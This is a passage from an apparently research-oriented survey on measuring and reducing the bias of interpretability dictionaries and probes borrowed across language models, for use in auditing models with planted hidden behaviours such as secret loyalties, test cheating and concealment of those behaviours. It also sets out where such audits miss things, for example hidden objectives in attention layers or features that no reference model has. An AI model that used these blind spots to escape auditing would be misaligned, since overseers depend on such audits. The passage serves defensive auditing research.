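Some of the similarity between models may come from a shared architecture rather than from learning. *Convergence Without Understanding* reports that untrained models with random weights scored as more similar to each other than trained ones did. Hu and colleagues used scrambled contexts and older word embeddings as controls, but these don't measure how similar untrained networks would be. *Convergence Without Understanding* also found that trained models were most alike in the layers that process the input, before the layers that produce the answer. Dictionaries for the input-processing layers should transfer best, but an auditor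 looking for hidden intentions may need the later layers.

#### Similar activations that do not work

A stricter test is to put one model's translated activations into another and measure how well the second model performs. Zhang and Xin did this with Pythia 160M and 410M on multi-step reasoning questions. Their linear map produced activations that closely matched the real ones, with a cosine similarity of 0.97 and an explained variance of 0.88. But when they replaced the larger model's activations with the translated ones, its accuracy fell from 8.8% to 0.3%. Rescaling the activations to their normal length raised it only to 0.8%.

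The map probably contributed to such a complete failure. Chen and colleagues made a similar replacement between two other Pythia models, and the combination still predicted text, though less well. Kotama and colleagues restored the normal mean and spread of every coordinate, while Zhang and Xin corrected only the overall length. The cosine of 0.97 may also overstate the similarity. In Kotama and colleagues' shared space, 65% of the squared length came from a component that was the same for every token, and such a component can make almost any two activations look similar.

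An auditor who chooses a reference model for its similarity to the new model may find that results still don't transfer. *Train Once, Transfer Where?* (2026) reports that better alignment between models does not mean better transfer of probes. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* reports much the same for interventions. All three pairs of text-generating models it tested had detectable similarity, but translated activations changed the output in only one pair. Mistral 7B had some of the best scores for finding the matching text, but inserting the translated activations into the model as it ran had no measurable effect.

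## How to measure the bias for a given target

An auditor with a borrowed dictionary needs to know how much it will miss in one particular target. The quantity to estimate is

```
loss from borrowing = recall with a dedicated dictionary − recall with the borrowed dictionary
```

where recall is the share of features or behaviours known to be in the target that the audit reports. The subtraction is needed because some models may be hard to audit with any dictionary, just as some populations are hard to impute from any panel. Nobody has a complete list of a real model's features, so an auditor can only approximate the loss by combining several checks:

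| Check | What it can detect | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| Measure the target's distance from each reference model | A target unlike anything in the reference set | The target's activations on several thousand texts |
| Leave out reference models and families | Dependence on one model or family | The reference models only |
| Compare with a dedicated dictionary | Features that the borrowed dictionary lacks | The target's activations on many millions of tokens |
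| Change the reference set | Findings that depend on the choice of references | The target's activations and several borrowed dictionaries |
| Plant known behaviours | Behaviours that the whole audit misses | The weights of the target or of similar models, and permission to train them |

No published audit seems to have run all five on the same target.

### Distance from the reference models

Linear-map retrieval, which Kim and colleagues used to screen models for the Universal Activation Bus, measures the distance between the target and a reference model with little compute. The score is how often a linear map from the target's activations to the reference model's picks out the matching text. When the researchers attached OLMo to the bus, retrieval stopped improving at about 10,000 text positions, so the sample can be fairly small.

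The score depends heavily on which texts are in the pool. OLMo's activations led to the right text more than 99% of the time in a general mixture, but only 61–69% in a pool of nine test sets, each with many similar texts. An auditor looking for deception should therefore use texts that differ mainly in whether someone is being deceptive.

Two measures of distance can rank the same models differently. *Five Architectures, One Shared Space* (Gabriel, Olawuyi and colleagues, 2026) compared four small Transformers with Mamba, a recurrent model. One measure was how often two models picked the same text as the closest match to a given text. Two Transformers agreed 39% of the time, but a Transformer and Mamba agreed only 23% of the time. With linear-map retrieval, Mamba was no longer the outlier, and the best score (97%) was for Mamba and SmolLM2. The gap on the first measure also almost disappeared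 when the researchers compared the models three quarters of the way through their layers instead of at the final layer. It therefore makes sense to use more than one measure and to apply each at the layer the borrowed tool reads.

A high score should also be compared with a baseline. Gabriel and colleagues compared which categories of text different models treated as similar. They found a correlation of 0.81 between models, but randomly shuffling the category labels still gave 0.63 on average.

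Distance is useful to an auditor only if it predicts what a borrowed tool will miss, and tests on probes and interventions have already found cases where it doesn't. *Medical foundation models converge less under label supervision* (2026) sets a good standard for testing this in X-ray image classifiers. It requires similarity and transfer to be correlated across all 153 pairs of 18 models before claiming that similarity enables transfer. Each model appears in 17 pairs, so one unusual model could create or hide a trend. To check for this, the study uses a jackknife, which recalculates the correlation with each model left out in turn.

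### Leaving out models and families

Before the target exists, the auditor can leave out each reference model in turn and attach it as if it were new, as Ognev and colleagues did with their four reference models. The test takes little compute for small models, since each run in that study took less than 50 minutes on one GPU.

If Gemma 2 9B stays in the set while Gemma 2 2B is left out, the test estimates how well the dictionary will handle another Gemma model. To estimate how well it will handle a model from a new developer, the auditor must leave out the whole Gemma family. That also shrinks the reference set, which could lower the score by itself. For comparison, the auditor can leave out the same number of unrelated models.

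The choice of score matters here too. Wu and Che trained one dictionary without Mistral and another without Qwen2.5, and measured both the variance left unexplained and the increase in next-token loss when reconstructions replaced the model's activations:

| Model | Unexplained variance, included | Unexplained variance, left out | Increase in loss, included | Increase in loss, left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
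| Mistral | 0.35 | 0.59 | 0.08 | 0.27 |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.53 | 0.73 | 0.05 | 1.04 |

Leaving a model out hurt Mistral slightly more than Qwen2.5 when measured by unexplained variance (0.24 against 0.20), but it hurt Qwen2.5 about five times as much as Mistral when measured by next-token loss. The part of Qwen2.5 that the dictionary failed to reconstruct evidently mattered a great deal for the model's predictions. An auditor who measured only unexplained variance would have concluded that the dictionary covered both models about equally well.

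One reference model can have far more influence than the rest. *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (2026), which tests answers rather than activations, uses nine models from four families to estimate the difficulty of test questions. Leaving out one model changed the estimates by a median of 0.029 to 0.223 logits (units of log-odds), depending on the model and the type of question. The largest change came from leaving out a Qwen model that was an outlier on one type of question. The paper then used models from four other families for validation, which is a harder test than leaving out members of the original set.

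Leave-one-out results apply to a new target only if it could plausibly have been one of the reference models. Kim and colleagues left out each of their five models in turn, and each one still led to the right text more than 99% of the time in the general mixture. But they had already excluded the candidates that didn't match Llama, so these scores are little evidence of how the bus would work for those candidates.

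### Comparison with a dedicated dictionary

If the auditor can record enough of the target's activations, they can test more directly by training a dedicated dictionary on them. Once the borrowed dictionary has a decoder for the target, the two dictionaries' directions lie in the same space. The auditor can then count a dedicated feature as recovered if some borrowed direction has a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with that feature's direction.

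It is worth checking that the matched features also fire on the same tokens. Lim and colleagues did this for dictionaries trained from different seeds, where a cosine above 0.7 did identify the same feature. The activations of matched features had a median correlation of 0.90, while those of second-best matches had a correlation of at most 0.03.

Two dedicated dictionaries with different seeds also disagree, so the auditor needs a second one as a baseline. Rare features are harder to recover in general, so the counts should be separated by how often features fire. Here is an invented example:

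| How often the feature fires | Recovered by the borrowed dictionary | Recovered by a second dedicated dictionary | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 1 token in 100 | 70% | 75% | 5 points |
| Between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000 | 40% | 60% | 20 points |
| Less than 1 in 10,000 | 10% | 12% | 2 points |

The middle row gives the best evidence against the borrowed dictionary, even though the dictionary scores lowest in the bottom row. The bottom row covers the rarest features, and a second dictionary, trained on the target itself, barely recovers those either. The comparison there can't show whether the reference set is to blame for missing them, and the small 2-point difference doesn't mean the borrowed dictionary handles rare features well.

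The baseline has to be measured on the target model, at the layer being audited. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), the share of features that recurred between seeds ranged from about 6% to about 70% across models and layers. An auditor who took the baseline from another model could easily mistake ordinary disagreement between seeds for an effect of the reference set, or overlook a real gap.

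Someone with only one dedicated dictionary could try to predict which of its features are stable. Lim and colleagues trained a classifier to do this from six statistics of a single dictionary, such as how crowded a feature's neighbourhood is. On the small Pythia model it was trained on, the classifier ranked a stable feature above an unstable one 87% of the time. On GPT-2, it did so only 41% of the time, which is worse than chance, but rescaling the statistics to GPT-2's own range raised this to 77%. The same quality score can therefore mean different things for different targets, as Rsq can in genetics.

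Small samples also cause errors. Lim and colleagues' minimum of 100 firings excludes features that fire on fewer than about one token in 13,000. By the same rule, a feature that fires once in a million tokens needs a sample of 100 million tokens. Ognev and colleagues searched 20,000 tokens for features that only one model used often. When they repeated the search with 100,000 tokens, only 22% of those features still qualified, while 36% turned out to be shared and 42% no longer fired often enough to count.

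Recording more ordinary text won't help with a behaviour that needs a trigger phrase, because the behaviour's features may never fire on that text. The check also can't find a feature that both dictionaries lack, as may have happened with grader awareness in Anthropic's audit of Mythos 5.

### Changing the reference set

The auditor can also repeat the whole audit with different reference sets and see which findings recur. Wu and Che never compare feature numbers between their two dictionaries, because feature 500 in one has no connection with feature 500 in the other. Matching features by their labels is risky too, since the same description can fit different features. It is safer to check that two features, one from each dictionary, fire on the same passages of the target and have similar effects when the auditor steers with them.

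If a finding disappears when the references change, the cause may be the references or the random seed. In the crosscoder comparison of Llama and Qwen, a Taiwan feature appeared in only two of three runs with the same two models. Each reference set therefore needs runs with several seeds before a missing finding can be attributed to the references.

Survival is also weaker evidence than it looks if the reference sets are related. Ecologists have a formula for estimating the size of an animal population from two rounds of trapping, and it illustrates the problem:

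```
estimated total = (found by audit 1 × found by audit 2) / found by both
```

Suppose one audit finds 20 features and the other finds 15, with 10 in common. The estimated total is 20 × 15 / 10 = 30. Together the audits found 25 different features, so about five are still missing. The formula assumes that the audits miss features independently. If the second reference set contains models closely related to those in the first, the audits might have 14 features in common. The estimated total then falls to 21.4, and since the audits found 21 different features, almost nothing appears to be missing. Features that are hard to find with any reference set also lower the estimate. The estimate is therefore better read as a minimum, and only if false alarms have been removed from both lists.

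### Planting known behaviours

The most direct way to measure recall is to train known behaviours into models and see how many the audit finds. If the auditor is allowed to fine-tune the target, copies of it are the best test models. Otherwise the auditor has to use models that resemble the target.

*AuditBench* is a set of 56 such models, all made from Llama 3.3 70B. Each has one of 14 behaviours, such as secretly favouring Russia's interests or inventing citations. Each behaviour comes in four versions, combining two ways of teaching it with two ways of training the model not to confess. An AI investigator audited each model 16 times with each set of tools. Using only ordinary chat, it identified 35.5% of the behaviours. The best tool, which generated many varied openings for the model to continue, raised this to 58.0%. Sparse autoencoder features helped little overall.

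#### Do results vary by model family?

*AuditBench* can't be used to measure this bias, because its main results all come from Llama. The researchers also made versions from Qwen3 14B, but only checked that these had the behaviours and rarely confessed to them. *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025) tested models from several families, but trained each oracle from the same base model as its targets. It also used different secrets for different families, so a score of 21% on secret words in Gemma can't be compared with 59% on hidden instructions in Llama.

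The best evidence comes from Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery* (a "model organism" is a model with a planted behaviour). They trained three harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food, into OLMo 2 1B and Gemma 3 1B, using up to seven training methods and matching how often the models showed each quirk. The training methods that made a quirk hardest to detect were much the same in both model families for some quirks, but the ranking of methods changed considerably for others. They conclude that a technique tested on one base model needs further tests before anyone relies on it for another.

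So the choice of target family affects the results, at least in models with about a billion parameters. None of these tests changed the family of the reference models while keeping the target the same. Szablewski and colleagues left sparse autoencoders out of their main results because they got so little valid signal from them.

#### What makes a fair test

A tool's failure to find a planted behaviour counts as a miss only if the model actually has the behaviour. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 *AuditBench* models for this, with ordinary Qwen3 14B as the control, and only seven passed. To pass, a model had to show its behaviour in more than half of its responses to suitable prompts and clearly more often than the control did.

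The training method can change the results as much as the tool does. Averaged over tools, the *AuditBench* investigator succeeded on 51.3% of audits of the easiest type of model and 22.2% of the hardest, although both types had the same 14 behaviours. Szablewski and colleagues found a similar difference with activation oracles, which identified 41.1% of quirks in models trained directly but 16.3% in models that had learned the quirk by imitating another model's answers. An auditor who compares a near model with a distant one should use the same mixture of training methods for both.

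The same training can also damage one model more than another. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) examined 19 of the models from *The Model Organism Lottery*. The logit lens, a tool that turns activations directly into likely words, recovered more of the quirk from models that had kept more of their general knowledge (a correlation of 0.76). If fine-tuning damages the distant model more, recall will be lower there even if the reference set is equally good for both. Wang and colleagues reduce the damage by averaging the fine-tuned weights with the original ones, which also weakens the quirk somewhat.

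It also helps to record what the dictionary revealed separately from what the auditor concluded, because a single recall figure would not distinguish gaps in the dictionary from mistakes by the auditor. In one *AuditBench* model, which cheats on programming tests, the dictionary showed features for the format of programming contest problems, but the investigator still failed to work out what the model was doing. In another, which is biased against AI regulation, access to the features raised success from one run in 16 to eight in 16.

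The definition of success also needs to be fixed. *Introspection Adapters* (2026) reports that a small add-on trained to make models describe their own behaviours worked on 50 of the 56 *AuditBench* models. But the 50 includes any model that described its behaviour at least some of the time, which is a much easier standard to meet than an investigator reliably identifying the behaviour.

The measured effect of the reference set also depends on the choice of planted behaviours. Almost any reference model will have features for flattery, so an auditor using a borrowed dictionary may find planted flattery even in a very unusual target. The test should include some behaviours built on concepts that the references probably lack.

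*Would this change your answer?* (2026) points out that nobody knows whether success with planted behaviours carries over to natural ones. Results on planted behaviours may well be too optimistic. Szablewski and colleagues also mixed quirks into OLMo's normal post-training data, which is closer to how a real flaw might arise, and these quirks were usually among the hardest to detect.

### A worked example

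Suppose an auditor plants the same 40 behaviours in two models, one close to the reference set and one distant. The borrowed dictionary finds 34 in the near model and 22 in the distant one:

| Test model | Found | Recall | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near | 34 of 40 | 0.85 | 0.71–0.93 |
| Distant | 22 of 40 | 0.55 | 0.40–0.69 |

The difference in recall is 0.30, with a 95% interval of about 0.10 to 0.47. The difference is therefore unlikely to be due to chance, but its size is very uncertain. The auditor would need about 200 planted behaviours to estimate a recall near 0.85 to within 5 percentage points.

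The intervals also assume that the 40 tests are independent. They might not be if the auditor used four versions of each of ten behaviours, as *AuditBench* did for its 14 behaviours, because tests of the same behaviour might succeed or fail together. In the worst case, the 40 tests are equivalent to only ten independent ones, and the interval for the distant model widens to about 0.27–0.80.

To find out whether the reference set caused the gap, the auditor repeats the test with dedicated dictionaries. If the auditor then finds 35 behaviours in the near model and 33 in the distant one, borrowing accounts for one miss in the near model and 11 in the distant one. If the auditor finds 35 and 23, borrowing accounts for one miss in each, and the distant model is harder to audit even with its own dictionary. Some of the 18 misses in the distant model might also be behaviours it never learned. If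 six were, recall would be 22 of 34, or 0.65.

These figures affect how reassuring a clean audit is. Suppose 10% of new models have a certain flaw and the audit never raises a false alarm. If recall is 0.85, the chance that a model has the flaw after the audit finds nothing is

```
0.10 × 0.15 / (0.10 × 0.15 + 0.90) = 1.6%
```

With a recall of 0.55, the remaining risk is 4.8%. The same clean report leaves three times as much risk for the distant model as for the near one, and a reader who knows only the near model's recall would not realise this.

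#### A target beyond the tested range

Suppose the near model is 0.2 from the reference set, the distant one 0.6, and the real target 0.9. A straight line through the two results predicts a recall of about 0.33, but a straight line fits any two points, so the data provide no evidence that recall falls linearly. Recall could level off near 0.55, or drop to almost nothing once the linear map between the models stops working. A sudden drop is realistic because the models that Kim and colleagues screened matched Llama either very well or hardly at all.

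Planting more behaviours in the same two models would narrow the intervals at 0.2 and 0.6, but it wouldn't help much at 0.9. The auditor needs test models at more distances, including at least one farther away than the target. If no such model is available, the auditor should report that recall for this target is unknown. Planting behaviours in a copy of the target avoids this problem, which is a good reason for developers to let auditors fine-tune.

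### The missing experiment

All these checks would be easier to interpret if someone had measured how recall changes when only the make-up of the reference set changes. The existing experiments also change something else. For example, when Kim and colleagues compared two, three and four reference models, they changed both the number of models and the mixture.

A suitable experiment could use two families with many small models, such as Qwen and Pythia. Researchers would set aside one target from each family and build three reference sets of four models each:

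- four Qwen models
- four Pythia models
- two of each

The models in each set should have similar sizes. All three sets should use the same dictionary size, number of active features, amount of training and attachment method. A method like SharedSAE drops passages that its reference models' tokenizers can't align, so each set could end up with different training data. Using only passages that the tokenizers of all the models in the experiment can align solves this.

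The researchers would then plant the same 40 behaviours in copies of both targets and give the results to auditors who don't know which reference set produced them. Each target is close to one set and distant from the other, so the design can separate the effect of a mismatch from the difficulty of the target. Here are some invented recall figures:

| References | Qwen target | Pythia target |
|---|---|---|
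| Four Qwen models | 0.85 | 0.60 |
| Four Pythia models | 0.60 | 0.75 |

```
effect of a mismatch = (0.85 + 0.75)/2 − (0.60 + 0.60)/2 = 0.20
```

In this example, behaviours are easier to find in the Qwen target, and the Qwen references are slightly better overall. Both advantages cancel out when the matched and mismatched averages are compared, because each average includes each family once as a target and once as a reference set. Results for the mixed set would show whether the dictionary needs all four close relatives or only two.

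The researchers should also count misattributions and false alarms, since a dictionary can have higher recall simply because it flags more. Dedicated dictionaries for the same targets would show how many behaviours an audit could be expected to find. Running at least three seeds for each reference set would show how much of the difference is due to chance.

The measurement takes a modest amount of compute for models with about a billion parameters. Ognev and colleagues needed about four hours on one GPU to train a dictionary on four models, so nine dictionaries (three sets with three seeds each) would take about 36 GPU-hours. Attaching all 80 altered targets to each dictionary would take about 560 more, assuming each of the 720 attachments takes 47 minutes, roughly as long as one of their leave-one-out runs. The total of around 600 GPU-hours is a little over twice what their whole project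 used. It doesn't include planting the behaviours or training the dedicated dictionaries.

This experiment would not show which difference between model families causes the loss. Qwen and Pythia differ in training data, tokenizer and details of architecture, and any of these could be the cause. To separate them, researchers would have to train small models from scratch that differ in only one respect, then repeat the experiment with those models.

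## How to reduce the bias

The remedy depends on what went wrong. If a probe ranks prompts correctly but flags too many of them, it only needs a new threshold, which takes a few hundred prompts to set. Covering a feature that every reference model lacks requires a new dictionary entry, and adding one can take hundreds of millions of tokens and new labels.

### Recalibrating a probe

A probe flags a prompt when its score passes a threshold. A different model can shift all the scores while mostly preserving their order, so the old threshold flags too many prompts or too few. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* tested probes for harmful requests on four base models and then, unchanged, on models developed from them. AUROC changed by between −0.015 and +0.053, so the probes still ranked prompts about as well. But when tested on harmless requests that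 sound harmful, they flagged 29–42% in the base models and 38–68% in versions distilled from a reasoning model.

*Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis* (2026) found a similar problem with a scanner for altered safety training. With thresholds chosen on the other models, the scanner classified only 10 of 14 models correctly.

Auditors can reduce the bias by running harmless prompts through the target model and setting the threshold so that, say, 5% of them score above it. *Train Once, Transfer Where?* did this for 30 pairs of models. Probes borrowed from another model then caught 81.1% of unsafe prompts, compared with 86.0% for probes trained on the target. However, the harmless prompts have to resemble those in the audit. When the threshold came from a different collection of harmless prompts, the false alarm rate was 31% for borrowed probes and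 27% for the targets' own probes, so most of the error came from the choice of prompts and little from borrowing.

The 81.1% figure comes from the simplest kind of probe, whose direction is the average activation on unsafe prompts minus the average on safe ones. Logistic regression, which tunes the direction to separate the reference model's safe and unsafe examples, caught only 50.7%. It puts more weight on directions in which activations vary little, and those directions match worst between models.

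Recalibration can't fix a probe that no longer ranks real cases above harmless ones. In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026), every probe transferred to Llama 3.2 3B from another model scored near chance on a truthfulness dataset, although the model's own probe worked well. If an auditor calibrated such a probe to a 5% false alarm rate on harmless prompts, it would catch only about 5% of real cases. The false alarm rate would still look acceptable, so the auditor would need some labelled examples to detect the failure.

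If the auditor can label examples on the target, a new probe may be better than a borrowed one. In *Train Once, Transfer Where?*, a borrowed probe performed as well as a new probe trained on between about four and 57 labelled examples from the target, depending on the task. Labels from the target are essential when the property is a behaviour of the model. For example, the prompts that make a model change its answer to please the user often differ between models, and AUROC for predicting this change fell from 0.78 to 0.71 after transfer.

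### Giving the target its own encoder and decoder

For a dictionary, the easiest fix is to fit both an encoder and a decoder to the target model and use the target to select the active features. This addresses omissions caused by using the reference models to select them. On a held-out Gemma model, it also gave much better reconstruction than fitting a decoder alone.

The labels seem to still apply after this step, at least for clear concepts. Ognev and colleagues followed six features in three attached models, where the features' activations correlated at 0.64 to 0.99 with those in the reference models. But they chose these six because each responded to its concept in all four reference models, so these features are probably among the easiest to carry over.

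The dictionary itself stays frozen, so a feature found only in the target model still has no entry of its own. Training may even map it to an entry whose label describes something else.

### Choosing which models to add

Adding a model to the reference set means retraining and relabelling the shared dictionary. The auditor can add a close relative of the target or a model from a new family.

A close relative is the better reference model when the auditor knows the target's origins and wants to describe its features, because the relative is the most likely to share them. For example, Wu and Che's dictionary reconstructed Qwen2.5 better with that model in the reference set, though part of the gain probably came from how they attached it.

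The same closeness is a drawback when the auditor compares models to find what is unusual, because a closely related reference model may share the target's flaw. It can also make a tool that learns what to report less reliable. In the guessing game, the oracle trained on a model with the same secret as the target named that secret least often.

New families are better in those cases and when one dictionary has to serve many future targets. The best evidence comes from probes. *Train Once, Transfer Where?* translated probes from several families into the target's coordinates and averaged their directions. On three tasks where single probes had room to improve, averaging closed 38–46% of the gap to the target's own probe, though the absolute gains were small (0.006 to 0.018 AUROC).

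Adding a second family of reference models helped more than adding a third, as one would expect from averaging. If the families' errors are independent, the second removes half the original error variance and the third removes only another sixth. A second family related to the first removes much less.

These probes detected properties that every model in the test could represent. Averaging gives no comparable benefit for a feature that only one family has. To capture such a feature, the dictionary needs at least one model from that family. It may also need more entries so that features common to all the families do not crowd out those found in only one.

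### Training extra features on the reconstruction error

An auditor can keep the borrowed dictionary, with its labels, and train a small second dictionary on whatever the first one fails to reconstruct. *Teach Old SAEs New Domain Tricks with Boosting* gives the objective:

```
e(x)  = x − x̂(x)                          error of the frozen dictionary
ê(x)  = D_new · TopK( E_new x + c_new )    extra features
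loss  = ‖ e(x) − ê(x) ‖² + sparsity term
final reconstruction = x̂(x) + ê(x)
```

The new encoder reads the full activation x, but its training target is only the error. The new decoder has no offset, so it adds nothing when none of the extra features fire. The researchers gave a dictionary for Qwen2.5 7B 1,024 extra features for each of several kinds of text, with about five active at a time. The table shows explained variance:

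| Text | Frozen dictionary | With extra features |
|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | 0.571 | 0.716 |
| Russian | 0.455 | 0.725 |
| UN debates | 0.693 | 0.774 |
| General web text | 0.719 | 0.717–0.719 |

Retraining the whole dictionary on the debates, by contrast, lowered explained variance on general text to 0.515. The extra features avoid that loss if they are trained on enough tokens. With fewer than 100 million, they could reduce explained variance on general text by as much as 31%, and their interference became negligible only after about 200 million.

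For some of the new features, the nearest old label is misleading. One responded to oxygen in chemical contexts, but the three most similar old features covered numerical thresholds, names of people and phrases about risk.

All of this concerns new text in the same model. In the closest test on a new model, Wu and Che trained a second dictionary on the error, and it picked up planted objectives. Neither experiment shows that the extra features have the right directions, and there is a geometric reason to doubt that they do.

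#### What the error alone can recover

Take the earlier dictionary with r1 = (1, 0, 0) and r2 = (0, 1, 0), and the target's own feature t = (0.6, 0, 0.8). When t fires alone at strength 2:

```
activation               x = (1.2, 0, 1.6)
frozen dictionary        x̂ = 1.2 r1 = (1.2, 0, 0)
error                    e = (0, 0, 1.6)
extra feature learned    d = (0, 0, 1), at strength 1.6
```

For given strengths a, the direction that best fits the errors e is Σ a·e / Σ a², a weighted sum of the errors. Every error here is at right angles to r1 and r2, so the new feature is too. It is (0, 0, 1) however much data the auditor uses, and its overlap with t is only 0.8.

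Reconstruction is now perfect, and the auditor can see that something new is present, which partly repairs the omission. But the audit still reports r1 at 1.2, so the misattribution remains. Steering would also mislead the auditor. Subtracting the new feature completely leaves (1.2, 0, 0), which has 36% of t's squared length, so the auditor might conclude that the feature influences behaviour less than it does.

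To recover t, the auditor has to fit the old and new scores together:

```
minimize  ‖ x − a₁ r1 − a₂ r2 − a₃ d ‖² + λ (a₁ + a₂ + a₃)
with all a ≥ 0 and ‖d‖ = 1
```

Freezing the old directions protects their labels, but their scores must be free to change. With d = (0, 0, 1), an exact reconstruction needs scores of 1.2 on r1 and 1.6 on d, for a penalty of 2.8λ. With d = (0.6, 0, 0.8), it needs only a score of 2 on d, for a penalty of 2λ. The penalty keeps falling as d turns from the first direction to the second, so for a small λ the fit settles very close to t.

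This works because t sometimes fires without r1. If t always fired at 2 alongside r1 at 3, the activation would be (4.2, 0, 1.6). Using the two correct features would incur a penalty of 5λ, while using a single feature in the direction of that activation would incur about 4.5λ, so the fit would merge them. The auditor therefore needs texts in which the suspected behaviour occurs without the behaviours that usually accompany it.

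*Teach Old SAEs New Domain Tricks with Boosting* also tried adding new features directly to the frozen dictionary and training only those. The paper suggests that the new features interfere with the old ones because they overlap. But the correct direction in the example overlaps r1 by 0.6, so some overlap may be a good sign. On Russian text, this design explained slightly more variance (0.741 against 0.725) but used more active features (71 against 62), and it did slightly worse on general text. The paper did not compare label accuracy, which would matter more to an auditor.

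### Learning what fine-tuning changed

If the target is a fine-tuned version of a model the auditor has, the auditor can learn the difference between the two directly. Reusing the earlier model's dictionary could miss a narrow change, such as one hidden objective, even if the dictionary preserves nearly all of the target's performance. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* cites a 2024 test on Mistral 7B in which the base model's dictionary preserved 98.85% of the chat model's predictive performance, compared with 99.01% for the chat model's own dictionary. The effect of a narrow change could fall within the 1.15% that the base model's dictionary did not preserve.

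#### Delta-Crosscoder

Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, adapted the crosscoder for narrow changes. They add a second loss for the difference between the two models' activations:

```
Δ          = x_tuned − x_base
delta loss = ‖ Δ − (D_tuned − D_base) z_own ‖²
```

Here z_own contains only the scores of features outside the part of the dictionary reserved for shared features. Suppose fine-tuning adds a vector of squared length 1 to an activation of squared length 100. An ordinary crosscoder that omits this vector loses only about 1% of the fine-tuned model's activation, but the same omission counts as a loss of 100% under the delta loss.

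The researchers made the difference larger by having each model answer 100,000 general prompts, then running both models on both sets of answers. This brings out whatever fine-tuning changed, even if the auditor doesn't know what that was.

Researchers tested Delta-Crosscoder and other crosscoders on ten models with one to nine billion parameters, which had been trained to state false claims as fact, hide a word, give harmful advice or express a preference for cats. For each model, they examined the three features with the most extreme relative decoder norms. They checked each feature by steering the model with it and reading the passages that activated it most. Delta-Crosscoder found a relevant feature in all ten models. An earlier crosscoder with designated shared features did so in six models, and ordinary BatchTopK crosscoders did so in four or five.

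The researchers knew what they were looking for, and by default their training data included the fine-tuning data where it was available. They report that leaving it out made no qualitative difference. In a blinder test, they gave a language model only the top passages and two steered answers and asked it to infer the purpose of the fine-tuning. It identified the hidden word perfectly but did worse on the preference for cats, which the target had acquired from number sequences. Steering with the cat feature also had weak and inconsistent effects on unrelated prompts.

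To check for false alarms, Kassem and colleagues compared a model with an identical copy. All relative norms for the non-shared features stayed between 0.492 and 0.506, so no feature looked exclusive to either model. This is an easy test, since Δ is exactly zero. A harder test would compare two models fine-tuned on the same harmless data in a different order.

#### Transcoder adapters

Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing*, modelled the change in computation instead of the change in activations. Besides attention, each Transformer layer contains a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each token separately. They kept the reasoning model's attention, put back the base model's MLPs, and trained a sparse set of features to make up the difference:

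```
h′ = h + Attention_tuned(h)
h″ = h′ + MLP_base(h′) + T(h′)
T(h′) = D · ReLU( E h′ + c ) + b
```

Training rewards T for reproducing the reasoning model's activations and predictions with as few active features as possible. On a reasoning model with seven billion parameters, the hybrid without T gave a different most likely next token from the reasoning model 28.5% of the time. Adding T reduced this to 13.6% with an average of 0.1 active features per token and to 9.2% with ten. Directly fine-tuning the MLPs on the same data reduced it to 8.5%, so the sparse features captured most of the improvement that changing the MLPs could provide.

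Only about 9% of the features concerned reasoning behaviour, such as writing "Wait" before reconsidering. About 48% looked like ordinary language features, and 37% concerned technical subjects. A set of 5,600 features accounted for the hesitation, and removing them shortened responses by more than half without lowering accuracy on three of four benchmarks. Even deliberate fine-tuning makes many changes with no obvious connection to its purpose, so an auditor would still have a long list to read.

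The adapter describes only changes to MLPs. If fine-tuning put a hidden objective into the attention layers, the combined model would show the resulting behavior, but no feature would mark it. Both methods also share a basic limitation of comparison, which is that neither Δ nor T should be expected to include a flaw the base model already had.

### Combining several reference sets

Repeating an audit with different reference sets gives the auditor several lists of findings, and keeping only what most of them agree on may seem prudent. A majority vote does remove false alarms, but it also removes what is peculiar to the target. Suppose three reference sets miss features independently:

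| Chance that one set finds the feature | At least two of three find it | At least one finds it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.97 | 0.999 |
| 0.3 | 0.22 | 0.66 |

Voting across reference sets improves recall for features that each set would probably find on its own, but it does worse than a single set for features that most sets miss. These include traits that the target shares with only one reference family and many of the rare behaviours that auditors look for.

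The better rule is to keep every finding, record how many reference sets produced it, and test it on the target model by steering and with behavioural tests. This raises recall but gives the auditor more false alarms to check. If three sets each produce 20 different false alarms, the auditor has 60 to check. Agreement between unrelated sets is still useful for deciding what to check first.

Combining the dictionaries themselves also keeps everything. Gadgil, Lin and Lee (2025), in *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders*, show that averaging the reconstructions of J dictionaries is the same as using one dictionary with all their features side by side:

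```
(1/J) Σ_j D_j z_j  =  [ D_1 … D_J ] · [ z_1/J ; … ; z_J/J ]
```

When three dictionaries are combined, dividing by J reduces a feature that only one of them contains to a third of its strength, while a common feature appears as three near-copies. An auditor who reads only the strongest features should therefore rank them by their original scores. Geneticists can average dosages from several panels more safely because every dosage refers to a known site, whereas a feature missing from two dictionaries has no counterpart in them to average.

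Gadgil and colleagues found that combining several dictionaries reconstructed activations better than using a single larger dictionary with the same number of features. All their dictionaries came from the same model and either used different random seeds or were trained in sequence, each on the previous one's error. Combining dictionaries can therefore recover features that one of them missed by chance, but the experiment gives no evidence about features that a whole reference set lacks.

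### Training a dedicated dictionary

Repairing a borrowed dictionary stops making sense when the target model differs too much from the reference models. Good signs of this are that a linear map can't match texts between the target and any reference model, that borrowed probes perform near chance where the target's own probe works, or that only a dedicated dictionary reveals planted behaviours. The first sign was clear in the screen by Kim and colleagues, but the auditor should try several reference models before giving up on borrowing.

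A dedicated dictionary removes the reference set's influence on which features exist and what their labels mean. It takes much more work, because auditors have to train the dictionary (Gadgil and colleagues used 800 million tokens for each of theirs) and write the labels from scratch. It also doesn't fix errors unrelated to borrowing, such as missing rare features and differences between seeds. Training with two or three seeds, on text that includes the situations under audit, is therefore a higher priority than a wider dictionary.

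The old reference set can still help the auditor label features. If a dedicated feature and a borrowed one fire on the same passages and have the same effect when steered, the auditor can reuse the borrowed feature's description. The auditor should label the unmatched features first.

### What an audit report should state

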